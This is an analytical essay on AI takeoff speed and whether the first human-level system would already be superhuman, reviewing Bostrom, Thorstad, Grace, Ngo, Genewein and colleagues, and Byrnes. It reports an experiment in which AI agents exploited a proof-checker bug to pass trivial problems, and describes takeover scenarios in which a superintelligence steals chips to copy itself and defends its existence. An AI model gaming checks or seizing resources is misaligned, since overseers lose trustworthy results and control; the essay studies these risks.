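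Grace set out Bostrom's chapter as a ten-step argument and did not think it held. Grace considered the most controversial step to be the one from human-level AI to the crossover, the point where the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom expected a project that reached the human level to attract a great deal of money and talent. But promising projects often attract investment without outweighing the rest of the world's work on the same problem. If a project did reach the crossover, the case for rapid growth would be stronger, although the system could still become harder to improve.

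### Do good ideas run out?

In the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects mainly to the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Supporters of the hypothesis often imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Anyone who expects that increase within months must therefore assume very fast growth through many doublings, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence.

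Fast growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, which had been growing faster and faster, and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects the same of AI mainly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose about eighteenfold. This counts against Bostrom's 18-month example, in which he took the growth rate from the history of computing and assumed that the effort behind it had been roughly constant.

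The chip figures can also support the other side. Doubling every two years over that period amounts to roughly a three-million-fold improvement. If the chips had been doing the research, and research effort had grown in proportion to their power, it would have grown by the same factor, when an eighteen-fold increase was enough to keep progress steady. This calculation favors the case for an explosion, since more transistors do not mean proportionally more intelligence and chip research needs factories as well as ideas. But it shows that diminishing returns are compatible with an intelligence explosion, because Thorstad's claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, and the amount of research would grow during an explosion.

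Benthall proposed a different kind of limit. Prediction is a large part of intelligence, and an AI could improve at it only so far by modifying itself. It could calculate more accurately only until its calculations were perfect, and faster only up to the limits of its hardware. It could not improve its starting assumptions without evidence, which it would have to gather from the outside world. These points are sound, but a limit matters for takeoff only if it is near the human level, and Benthall gave no reason to think that it is. An AI that could earn money could also buy hardware and data.

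### Waiting for experiments

Even a superintelligence might have to wait for the results of real-world tests. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examined this with a simulation in which software agents tested hypotheses, only some of which led to new capabilities. An agent's intelligence was the probability that it picked the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. This probability was 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one, and each test took the same time for both.

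When the pool had no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the regular one, because even a random choice was often good. It finished 7.5 times as fast when three quarters of the pool was useless. Its own time rose only from about 12 steps to 13, so the larger advantage came almost entirely from the regular agent wasting more time.

Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma. Superintelligence gives a large advantage only on hard problems, but in the physical world those problems need slow experiments. In one set of runs, each test took 100 times as long as in the digital case, and an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Luuk also proved that the advantage can never exceed the ratio between the two agents' intelligence scores, which is nine here.

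That ceiling simply follows from the scores Luuk chose, and with a regular agent at 0.01 it would have been ninety. The model also doesn't let an agent design a quicker experiment or work out an answer from what is already known. Luuk lists knowledge gained by reasoning alone among the things the model leaves out. The simulation clearly shows what follows if intelligence only helps with choosing what to test, but it is weak evidence about how much faster a real superintelligence would be.

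Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, since its tests can run at the speed of a computer. Most AI research is digital, so in the brain-in-a-box scenario slow laboratory work may do little to delay a takeoff in software, though large training runs still take time. Slow laboratory work would do more to delay later steps, such as Yudkowsky's molecular nanotechnology, unless the system could get what it wanted by persuading people or breaking into computers.

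### Google DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) updated much of this debate in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind. They describe four ways AI could get from the level of a typical person to superintelligence.

The first route past the human level is scale. By one estimate, hardware improves about 1.5-fold each year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by roughly ten each year. Even if no individual system became cleverer than a person, developers could eventually run millions of fast copies.

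Progress could also come from a new kind of AI, which is the hardest pathway to forecast. Or superintelligence could emerge from a large group of AI agents that divide work as a company or market does. The fourth pathway is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues define more broadly than Bostrom did. AI can improve AI by designing better systems, but also by producing better training data, or by specialising and using the time saved to specialise further.

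Several of these could happen at once and reinforce each other, but not all of them lead to a brain in a box. A new kind of AI could give one project a sudden lead, whereas a market of agents with many owners would have no single system at its centre. A million copies of one model controlled by one company would be harder to classify, but they can be treated as one system when considering who ends up with power.

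The report also lists seven sources of friction, each with something that could reduce it.

| Friction | What could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Income from AI, more efficient systems and new infrastructure |
| Today's neural networks are not enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
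| Research gets harder | Many more artificial researchers, working more efficiently |
| AI cannot form new concepts beyond those in human data | Learning from direct interaction with the world, or large groups of agents |
| Nobody can reliably evaluate superhuman work | AI that helps to create and check tests |
| Governments or the public force a slowdown | Economic pressure and international competition |

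Thorstad's main objection is that research gets harder as it advances, but Genewein and colleagues think this may slow progress only slightly. Training more human researchers takes years, while a company could multiply its artificial ones by about twenty within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Their view seems right for the thinking part of research, but the artificial researchers would still have to share computers for their experiments and wait for the results.

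Evaluation may be the more serious problem for recursive self-improvement, because a system can only improve reliably if something can distinguish better from worse. The report describes an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop it. A self-improvement loop with a similar flaw could produce systems that scored higher without being better at research.

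Genewein and colleagues do not predict how these forces will balance out. Growth could be hyperbolic for a while and then flatten into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what level. They suggest that if progress keeps accelerating, AI might lead to breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another, causing a series of transformations rather than a single great change when human-level AI arrives.

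Change could still be very fast. Software might improve enormously in weeks, while new drugs would still have to go through trials and new power stations would still have to be built. Such a series would give people more time than the original story does, unless the system could take control using only the abilities that came first.

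## The models of 2026: would the first such system already exceed humans?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's growth models treat intelligence as a single quantity. A real system has many abilities, and it may reach human level in one of them years before another. If its abilities are uneven in this way, the first system that can do everything a human can will already do much of it far better than humans.

### The weakest skill sets the date

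Katja Grace argued in September 2014, in the opening post of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, that a machine might look "very super-human" by the time it matched a human at every mental skill, because it would have to wait for its weakest skill to catch up.

A system might be eight times as good as a human at one skill, equal to a human at a second and a quarter as good at a third. Its lead over humans when it first matches them at all three depends on how fast each skill improves.

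| Case | Levels at the start | Weakest skill reaches human level | Levels on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill doubles each year | 8, 1 and 1/4 | After 2 years | 32, 4 and 1 |
| The weakest doubles only every two years | 8, 1 and 1/4 | After 4 years | 128, 16 and 1 |
| All start level and double each year | 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 | After 2 years | 1, 1 and 1 |

When every skill doubles each year, the strongest stays 32 times as high as the weakest. It will therefore be 32 times the human level when the weakest skill reaches that level and the system arrives. If the weakest skill improves more slowly than the others, the system arrives later and with a larger lead. If all the skills start level and improve together, none is superhuman when the system arrives. The definition guarantees only that the other skills will be no worse than a human's, and whether they will be much better depends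 on the skill profiles of real systems.

"Eight times as good" makes sense for output per hour, but not for accuracy at a task that a person can already do without error, such as reading a clock. A machine can be superhuman at such a task only by being faster or cheaper.

The same rule applies to superintelligence, which also requires strength at virtually everything, but with a higher threshold. If the threshold were eight times the human level in all three skills, the system in the first row would need three more years to reach it, and the system in the second row would need six. A system could therefore be better than people at nearly everything when it arrives and still be years away from superintelligence.

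### Short tasks and long ones

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed sorting AI systems by the length of the tasks they can handle. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI can found a start-up or become proficient in a new field. Ngo thought a one-year AGI could do basically everything, since people can almost always split longer projects into parts.

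Ngo expected AI systems to master long tasks last, because a system drifts further from the situations in its training as a task goes on, and because training on long tasks takes more time and computing power. This leads to another version of Grace's argument, that the first system able to handle tasks of a given length will be far better than any human at tasks a hundredth as long.

The trend in AI gives a rough idea of the size of that lead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews measurements by the research organisation METR, which found that the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it takes nearly four years to progress from jobs that take a person an hour or two to month-long projects, which are about a hundred times longer. A system that had just mastered month-long projects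 would therefore have had those years to improve at the shorter jobs. But the measurements mostly concern software, and 50% reliability is a low standard. Toby Ord found that the same data imply AI can complete tasks only about a quarter as long with 80% reliability.

Ngo's scale also covers groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

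Ngo's test is easier to pass than Grace's because it requires most tasks, not all. A one-month AGI could run a company and still fail at something a child can do in a second.

### What software has from the start

Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system with roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They also list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve.

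| Advantage | What software can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Read a book in several hours |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or along more lines at once, on more hardware | Think at a more or less fixed speed |
| Memory | Memorise a large part of the internet | Hold a few things in mind and forget most of what they read |
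| Changing hardware | Move to a better computer | Keep the same brain for life |
| Exact copying | Duplicate itself with everything it has learned | Train a successor over years |
| Sharing experience | Pass what one copy learned directly to the others | Explain it in words |

These advantages would matter even for a system that reasoned no better than a typical person. Its owner could assign a thousand copies to a thousand jobs, then give each copy what the others had learned. But a system would not automatically have these advantages. GPT-5 scored only three points out of ten for speed on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Genewein and colleagues note that one system's recorded experience may not be enough to teach another how to make decisions.

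Such a system would still be far below what Genewein and colleagues call superintelligence. They reserve the term for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time.

### The uneven profile of GPT-5

Models have improved unevenly on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use. GPT-5 scored 57 in total, about double the 27 for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and reasoning about unfamiliar problems from 0 to 7, but speed stayed at 3, retrieval of stored knowledge at 4 and storage of new long-term memories at 0. This resembles the second row of the example, in which the strong skills improve faster than the weakest one.

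An overall score conceals such gaps, because a high mark in one area makes up for a low mark in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the results with a family of averages that can be made stricter step by step:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the separate areas. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weak scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score, which is Grace's rule. Fourati put GPT-5 at 58 on the ordinary average and at 24 on a measure that averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. When p was −1, the score was 0.

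The exact figure of 24 means little, because it depends partly on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for scores of zero. Fourati also rejects the pure minimum as a measure of progress, since it changes only when the weakest skill does. That objection is a good one, but it doesn't weaken Grace's argument. By her definition, a model can improve enormously for years and still be below human level until its last weak skill reaches that level.

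The unevenness appears in systems from more than one company. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including working memory and understanding what other people think. Scores differed more between capabilities than between model families. If rivals share the same weak spots, a project that overcomes the last one may be ahead of them only in that capability.

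### How quickly a weak skill can catch up

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test made up of small computer games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by August, as The Decoder reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls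 this a surprise, because the organisation had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long conversations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher score, from the adapted setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is more relevant to what a brain in a box could do, because its owner would use whatever software made it work best.

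ARC Prize says the result does not prove AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Training on similar games may also have helped. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code correctly without having been given it.

AI had reached human level on this skill, but at a much higher cost than people. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, the cheapest run would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts.

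Still, AI went from almost no ability at a skill to better than a typical person in about six months, which was unusually quick. In the cases that Margondai and colleagues reviewed, AI usually took one or two years to go from well below experts to their level or above. So if AI is very bad at a skill today, that is weak evidence that human-level AI is far away.

### Easy questions and reliable answers

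Other weaknesses appear only when a model has to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and calculated two scores from the results. The ceiling is the chance that a model gets at least one of sixteen attempts right, four at each variant, and the floor is the chance that it gets all sixteen right. The ceiling was 100% for the five best models, but their floors averaged 85.8%. Small error rates add up over sixteen attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind it on the floor.

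The floor also varies with the type of question, as the results for three leading models show.

| Type of question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 98.3% | 97.5% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Space and position | 90.1% | 86.4% | 74.3% |
| Vision | 90.2% | 77.3% | 62.4% |

Visual errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. The AI judge that assigned these causes was one of the models being tested, but a second judge from another company produced almost the same share.

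The results for people make it less clear that AI sight is still below the human level. On the original question from each family, a single human rater was right 90.8% of the time, while the five best models got 96% to 98% of all the questions right on a single attempt. The selection of questions even favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three of four raters had solved and at least one model had got wrong.

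Kelly and colleagues did not have people answer every variant repeatedly, so there is no human measure of consistency to compare with the model's. If a person's slips were independent and equally likely on every question, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get four variants in a row right about 68% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen attempts right 92.4% of the time. Its remaining errors are probably rarer than a person's, though they may look more foolish.

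### Theorems and housework

The gap between the two extremes of the profile is much larger. Margondai and colleagues describe rapid progress in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and days of computing time. A year later, a single model reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants.

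By late 2026, AI had gone far beyond competition problems and achieved some results that no mathematician had. Kelly and colleagues mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The hypothesis is a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Genewein and colleagues add a proof that solutions to a form of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch.

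Robots, by contrast, succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Most definitions of human-level AI exclude physical work. But if "everything a human can do" includes cooking and cleaning, robotics could well determine when the first such system arrives, and by then AI's lead in mathematics would be far larger than it is now.

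Other skills fall between these extremes. People learn from much less material than language models do. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. People also had an advantage on long projects until recently. In one comparison from the 2025 AI Index, AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours for a research task, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. That result is already old, and Genewein and colleagues mention a case from 2026 in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

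GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and it was still the latest model listed on the project's website in August 2026. Recent models are better at keeping notes and condensing what they have seen, as the games showed, but this is different from learning permanently from experience. Long-term learning is therefore a good candidate for the last cognitive skill to reach the human mark, though there is no recent score on the same scale.

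### Strengths that stand in for weaknesses

An AI system may not meet the definition until its weakest skill reaches human level, but it can have consequences before then, because it can often use a different mix of abilities to get the same result as a person. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably still had worse judgement about a position, but they made up for it by examining many more moves.

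One commenter on Grace's 2014 post used this to criticise the whole threshold. The skills that make a system dangerous differ from the skills a person has, so a machine could be "quite deficient in some ways" and still be extremely dangerous. A lone genius with few resources is not much of a threat. People become powerful by working in groups and using knowledge others have accumulated, and copies of an AI system could do both.

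Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of such substitutes, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot form new memories can keep a whole project in its working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They argue that relying on working memory in this way takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part.

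The comparison fits a job that needs every ability at once. It fits less well when a person or another program can supply the missing part, as coworkers do in any company. A business could therefore get most of the benefit from a system that sees badly, if someone else looks at the pictures. A system trying to take control against human opposition would have fewer ways to get that help, and its opponents would be looking for its weak spots. Some Go programs that could beat the best professionals had a blind spot that let moderately strong players beat them once they knew about it.

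Some strengths also do little for particular weaknesses. Longer thinking, for example, helped Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a lot in mathematics and rule-following but very little in vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the model's thinking time, its floor fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and rule-following but by only 3.1 points in vision.

For practical purposes, it makes more sense to name the abilities that matter than to wait for all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI:

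- **Pandemic AI** can design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Self-sustaining AI** can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can run the entire process of AI research without people, the milestone at the centre of the scenario *AI 2027*.
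- **Replacement AI** does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

The first two need no skill at housework and perhaps little long-term memory, but the last needs both. A government that watched only for human-level AI could miss the first threat and expect the end of human employment too soon.

### Could all the skills arrive together?

The third row of the example, where all skills cross the human mark on the same day, would be more plausible if those skills all came from one general way of learning. Human abilities give some support to this. Fourati cites the long-standing finding that people who do well in one broad area of mental ability tend to do well in the others. Steven Byrnes's version of the brain-in-a-box scenario relies on a single powerful learner of this kind. His favourite precedent is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that passed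 quickly through the human range.

The results from Humanity's First Exam hint at the same thing. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall, and its scores were also unusually even, with less than ten percentage points between its best and worst types of question. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 had gaps of about twenty points. But scores bunch together as they approach 100%, so an easy test will make any very good model look even.

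A deeper problem with expecting a flat profile is that the human profile is not flat. Evolution made people very good at seeing and moving and rather bad at arithmetic, so a machine that learned everything equally well by some neutral standard would still look uneven next to a person. Kelly and colleagues found that human raters were most accurate on questions about vision and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, while the reverse was true of the models. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. To reach the human level everywhere at once, a general learner would need something close to human strengths and weaknesses, and nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

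Because AI skills are uneven, the first system to match people at everything would already exceed them at most things, which supports part of the brain-in-a-box scenario. But people would have seen superhuman mathematics or hacking for years before the last weak skill caught up. They would have had time to change their laws and defences, and other companies would have had time to copy the strengths. The world would then no longer be much like today's, which weakens another part of the scenario.

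A flat profile fits the brain-in-a-box scenario better because it gives no such warning. If growth is fast, a flat profile also makes little difference to what happens next. A system whose skills all doubled every week would only match humans on the first day but would be sixteen times better four weeks later.

### Are humans general at all?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the comparison with humans. They argue that people seem general only because they do not notice the many things they cannot do. They write that people are bad at chess by any standard other than a human one. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily.

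Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

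Both sides can be right because they are using different standards. Goldfeder and colleagues show that the list of human skills has no special status in theory, but it does in practice, because people built companies, armies and laboratories around what people can do. A system that could do all of those things could run those institutions, and the brain-in-a-box scenario requires only this kind of generality.

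Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and could also take on useful tasks that are beyond them. They would measure it mainly by how quickly it learned something new. This would change Grace's argument considerably, because the system's weakest ability to learn would matter rather than its weakest skill. A system with serious gaps when tested could still be dangerous if it could close each one in an afternoon.

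They also predict that specialised systems will beat general ones, because a system that spreads limited resources over more tasks has less for each. If so, a single brain in a box would do worse than a collection of specialists. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the real world contains only a small and fairly orderly part of all possible problems, and skills learned for one of them often help with another. The models of 2026 are also evidence against the prediction, since the same general models can write software, solve mathematical problems and play unfamiliar games, although specialists may still be cheaper.

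### Work that no program can mark

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks is growing. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a likely reason. Today's reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and a program can tell exactly whether an answer is right. In such a field, developers can have a model produce many problems and attempted solutions, keep the solutions that pass the check, train the model on them and repeat.

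Mathematics and programming suit this method well, because proof checkers and software tests can mark an answer almost immediately. No such checker exists for a company's strategy or a choice of research question. It may take years to find out whether such a decision was good, and even then people may disagree.

This is a serious objection to the idea that human-level AI is close, but it strengthens Grace's argument about what such a system would be like. Open-ended judgement would be the slow skill in the second row of the example. The longer it takes to reach human level, the further above human level the checkable skills will be by then.

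Models have, however, improved at open-ended work. Margondai and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI compared models with experienced professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals, judging the results without knowing who had produced them, rated the best model of 2025 at least as highly as the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. Performance had roughly tripled in a year. The test covers finished documents and similar products, so it is weaker evidence about decisions that take years to prove right or wrong.

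The judges in that test often disagreed with each other. If experts cannot grade the last weak skill consistently, they may never agree on the day AI became human-level, even in retrospect.

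## Steven Byrnes's 2025 version: a new kind of AI from a small team

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, expects language models to stop short of superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the fullest recent defence of the brain-in-a-box scenario, he predicts that a different kind of AI will replace them. A small team would develop it on cheap hardware, and it would go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years. If he is right, the uneven skills of the 2026 models are poor evidence about the first system that can do everything a human can, because that system will learn differently.

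Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. In his essay, he mostly works out what would follow if this path were blocked, rather than arguing at length that it is.

### One learning method for everything

The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles much of perception, language and reasoning. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out more or less random, and that a single general learning method produces nearly everything it can do later. He calls this method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

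He argues that the method has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain must fit into the human genome, which is rather small. It also has to be very general, because people have invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain that has changed little since the split from chimpanzees, and they needed none of these on the African savannah.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes says that someone with a complete and correct theory could write a program that did what the cortex does, including founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Nobody has written such a program, so he concludes that an important learning method remains undiscovered.

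Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn on the job, as a human restaurant owner does, so nobody would have to adapt it to each kind of work. To prepare a language model to run a restaurant, developers might instead collect emails and files from hundreds of successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. The new AI would not know everything at first, but if someone asked it about a subject missing from its training, such as cryptocurrency, it might spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand the subject better than any human expert.

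Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this makes them useful quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. His example of learning without such a limit is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without being taught a language with a grammar. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not invent one.

Developers also train their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that this adds much less than imitation does. In his invented example, an untrained model has one chance in 10^100 of completing a task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore doubles the chance about 322 times, compared with about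 ten times for reinforcement learning.

But as Byrnes accepts, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is useless for most purposes, and one that succeeds 90% of the time is not. His calculation is a good reason to think that most of what a language model can do originally came from people, but a weaker reason to think that practice cannot take it much further.

### Cheap training and a short gap

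Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. That is roughly consistent with his estimate, since ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 calculations a second, would need 23 days at full speed. A single gaming card might take many months.

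These estimates come from Byrnes's views about which calculations the brain performs, and other people reach different totals. One commenter on the essay put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23, which is fifteen times as much, and its cost in 2025 at about $200,000. A small company could afford that, so the scenario would still be possible if Byrnes's estimate were fifteen times too low, but not if it were a million times too low.

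Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research after the new method first does something impressive that points towards human-level AI. Thirty researchers could do even the upper figure in a year. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as needing millions of person-years to cross the same gap with language models.

A new method may need decades of work before it can do something that language models cannot. Language models can already do so much that the method would attract little money or attention until then, and Byrnes thinks reaching that point is most of the work. In 2025 he guessed that the new method was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

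He expects the gap to last between zero and two years of calendar time. It would be close to zero if a single training run produced both the first impressive system and superintelligence within the same week. A team with a large lead and very good secrecy could choose to go slowly and test each step, but he thinks that would realistically add only months.

### Fast without self-improvement

Byrnes uses Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of progress is effort divided by difficulty, to explain how he differs from people who expect a fast takeoff from language models. They think improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that effort will grow faster than difficulty as AI takes over the research. Byrnes thinks improving AI will be easy once researchers have the right method, so an ordinary number of human researchers could produce a fast takeoff.

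His version therefore doesn't need recursive self-improvement, and he thinks Yudkowsky put too much emphasis on it. An AI good enough to redesign itself would have to be good at solving unfamiliar problems in general, and by then it would already be far ahead of people in other fields. The system's own AI research could shorten the last part of the takeoff, but the "critical and controversial part" would be over.

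The makers of a system that reached human level could still easily improve it. They could speed it up and copy it, like other software, and they could also give it more artificial neurons or make it more interested in ideas than in status and gossip. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a million sped-up copies of someone even cleverer than von Neumann, all sharing their thoughts.

Byrnes's version avoids some of the objections to Bostrom's account. Thorstad doubted that research could sustain very fast growth through many doublings, but Byrnes's argument requires only one large step and a few obvious improvements. However, it depends far more than Bostrom's on whether that large step exists.

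### Why nobody would be ready

Byrnes expects this superintelligence to arrive before its makers have sold the new kind of AI to anyone, and perhaps before they have used it much themselves. The new AI would be less useful than a language model until shortly before it became superintelligent. Research would cost so little that the team would have no urgent need for customers, and an engineer could always achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Better language models would be everywhere by then, and people would take them for granted, but the world might otherwise look much as it does now.

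Cheap training makes it harder to explain why one system would be far ahead. Byrnes expects the crucial research to come from people who test small models and publish their results and code online. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they had the method, which also makes him pessimistic about regulation. If a training run takes two weeks, a rival that copies the method may be only two weeks behind.

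Byrnes answers that the first system could use its power to get more power. If it stole some computer chips, it could run more copies of itself and steal more chips. Even a short lead could then be long enough. This part of the argument depends on what a superintelligence could do in a couple of weeks, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of training one.

Christiano had suggested that well-behaved AI systems could protect the world by using up the opportunities that a hostile system would need. They might secure computers that nobody had yet hacked, or bid up the price of spare chips. Byrnes replies that a world with no opportunities left for a mediocre AI could still offer plenty to a superintelligence. He argues that even if takeoff happened in three or five stages, at least one stage would be a big enough jump to overwhelm everything before it. This argument would be much less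 convincing if there were fifty stages. Byrnes thinks such gradual progress is implausible, but this is what he and Christiano disagree about.

Byrnes also expects the AI to be able to survive without people almost as soon as it exists, because there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. One commenter objected that the chips and robots depend on human industry and would stop working within weeks or months of its collapse. Byrnes thinks one solar-powered chip and a remote-controlled robot able to build others would be enough to start again. Cotra, by contrast, treats self-sufficiency as a late milestone that requires a large stock of robots and factories. Abundant computing power supports Byrnes's view, but the robots would still have to be built.

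### AlphaZero and the long history of chess

Byrnes compares the new kind of AI to Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had no human games to copy and started from random moves. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little. He expects a brain-like AI to develop the same way in every field.

DeepMind's results from 2017 show how quickly such a program can improve. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, used a similar method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. After about four hours of training in chess, it overtook Stockfish, a program already much stronger than any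 person.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined how quickly AlphaGo Zero passed through the range of human skill. By his reading of the published training curve, the program was about as good as the world's thousandth-best player after 15 hours and somewhat better than the best after 40.

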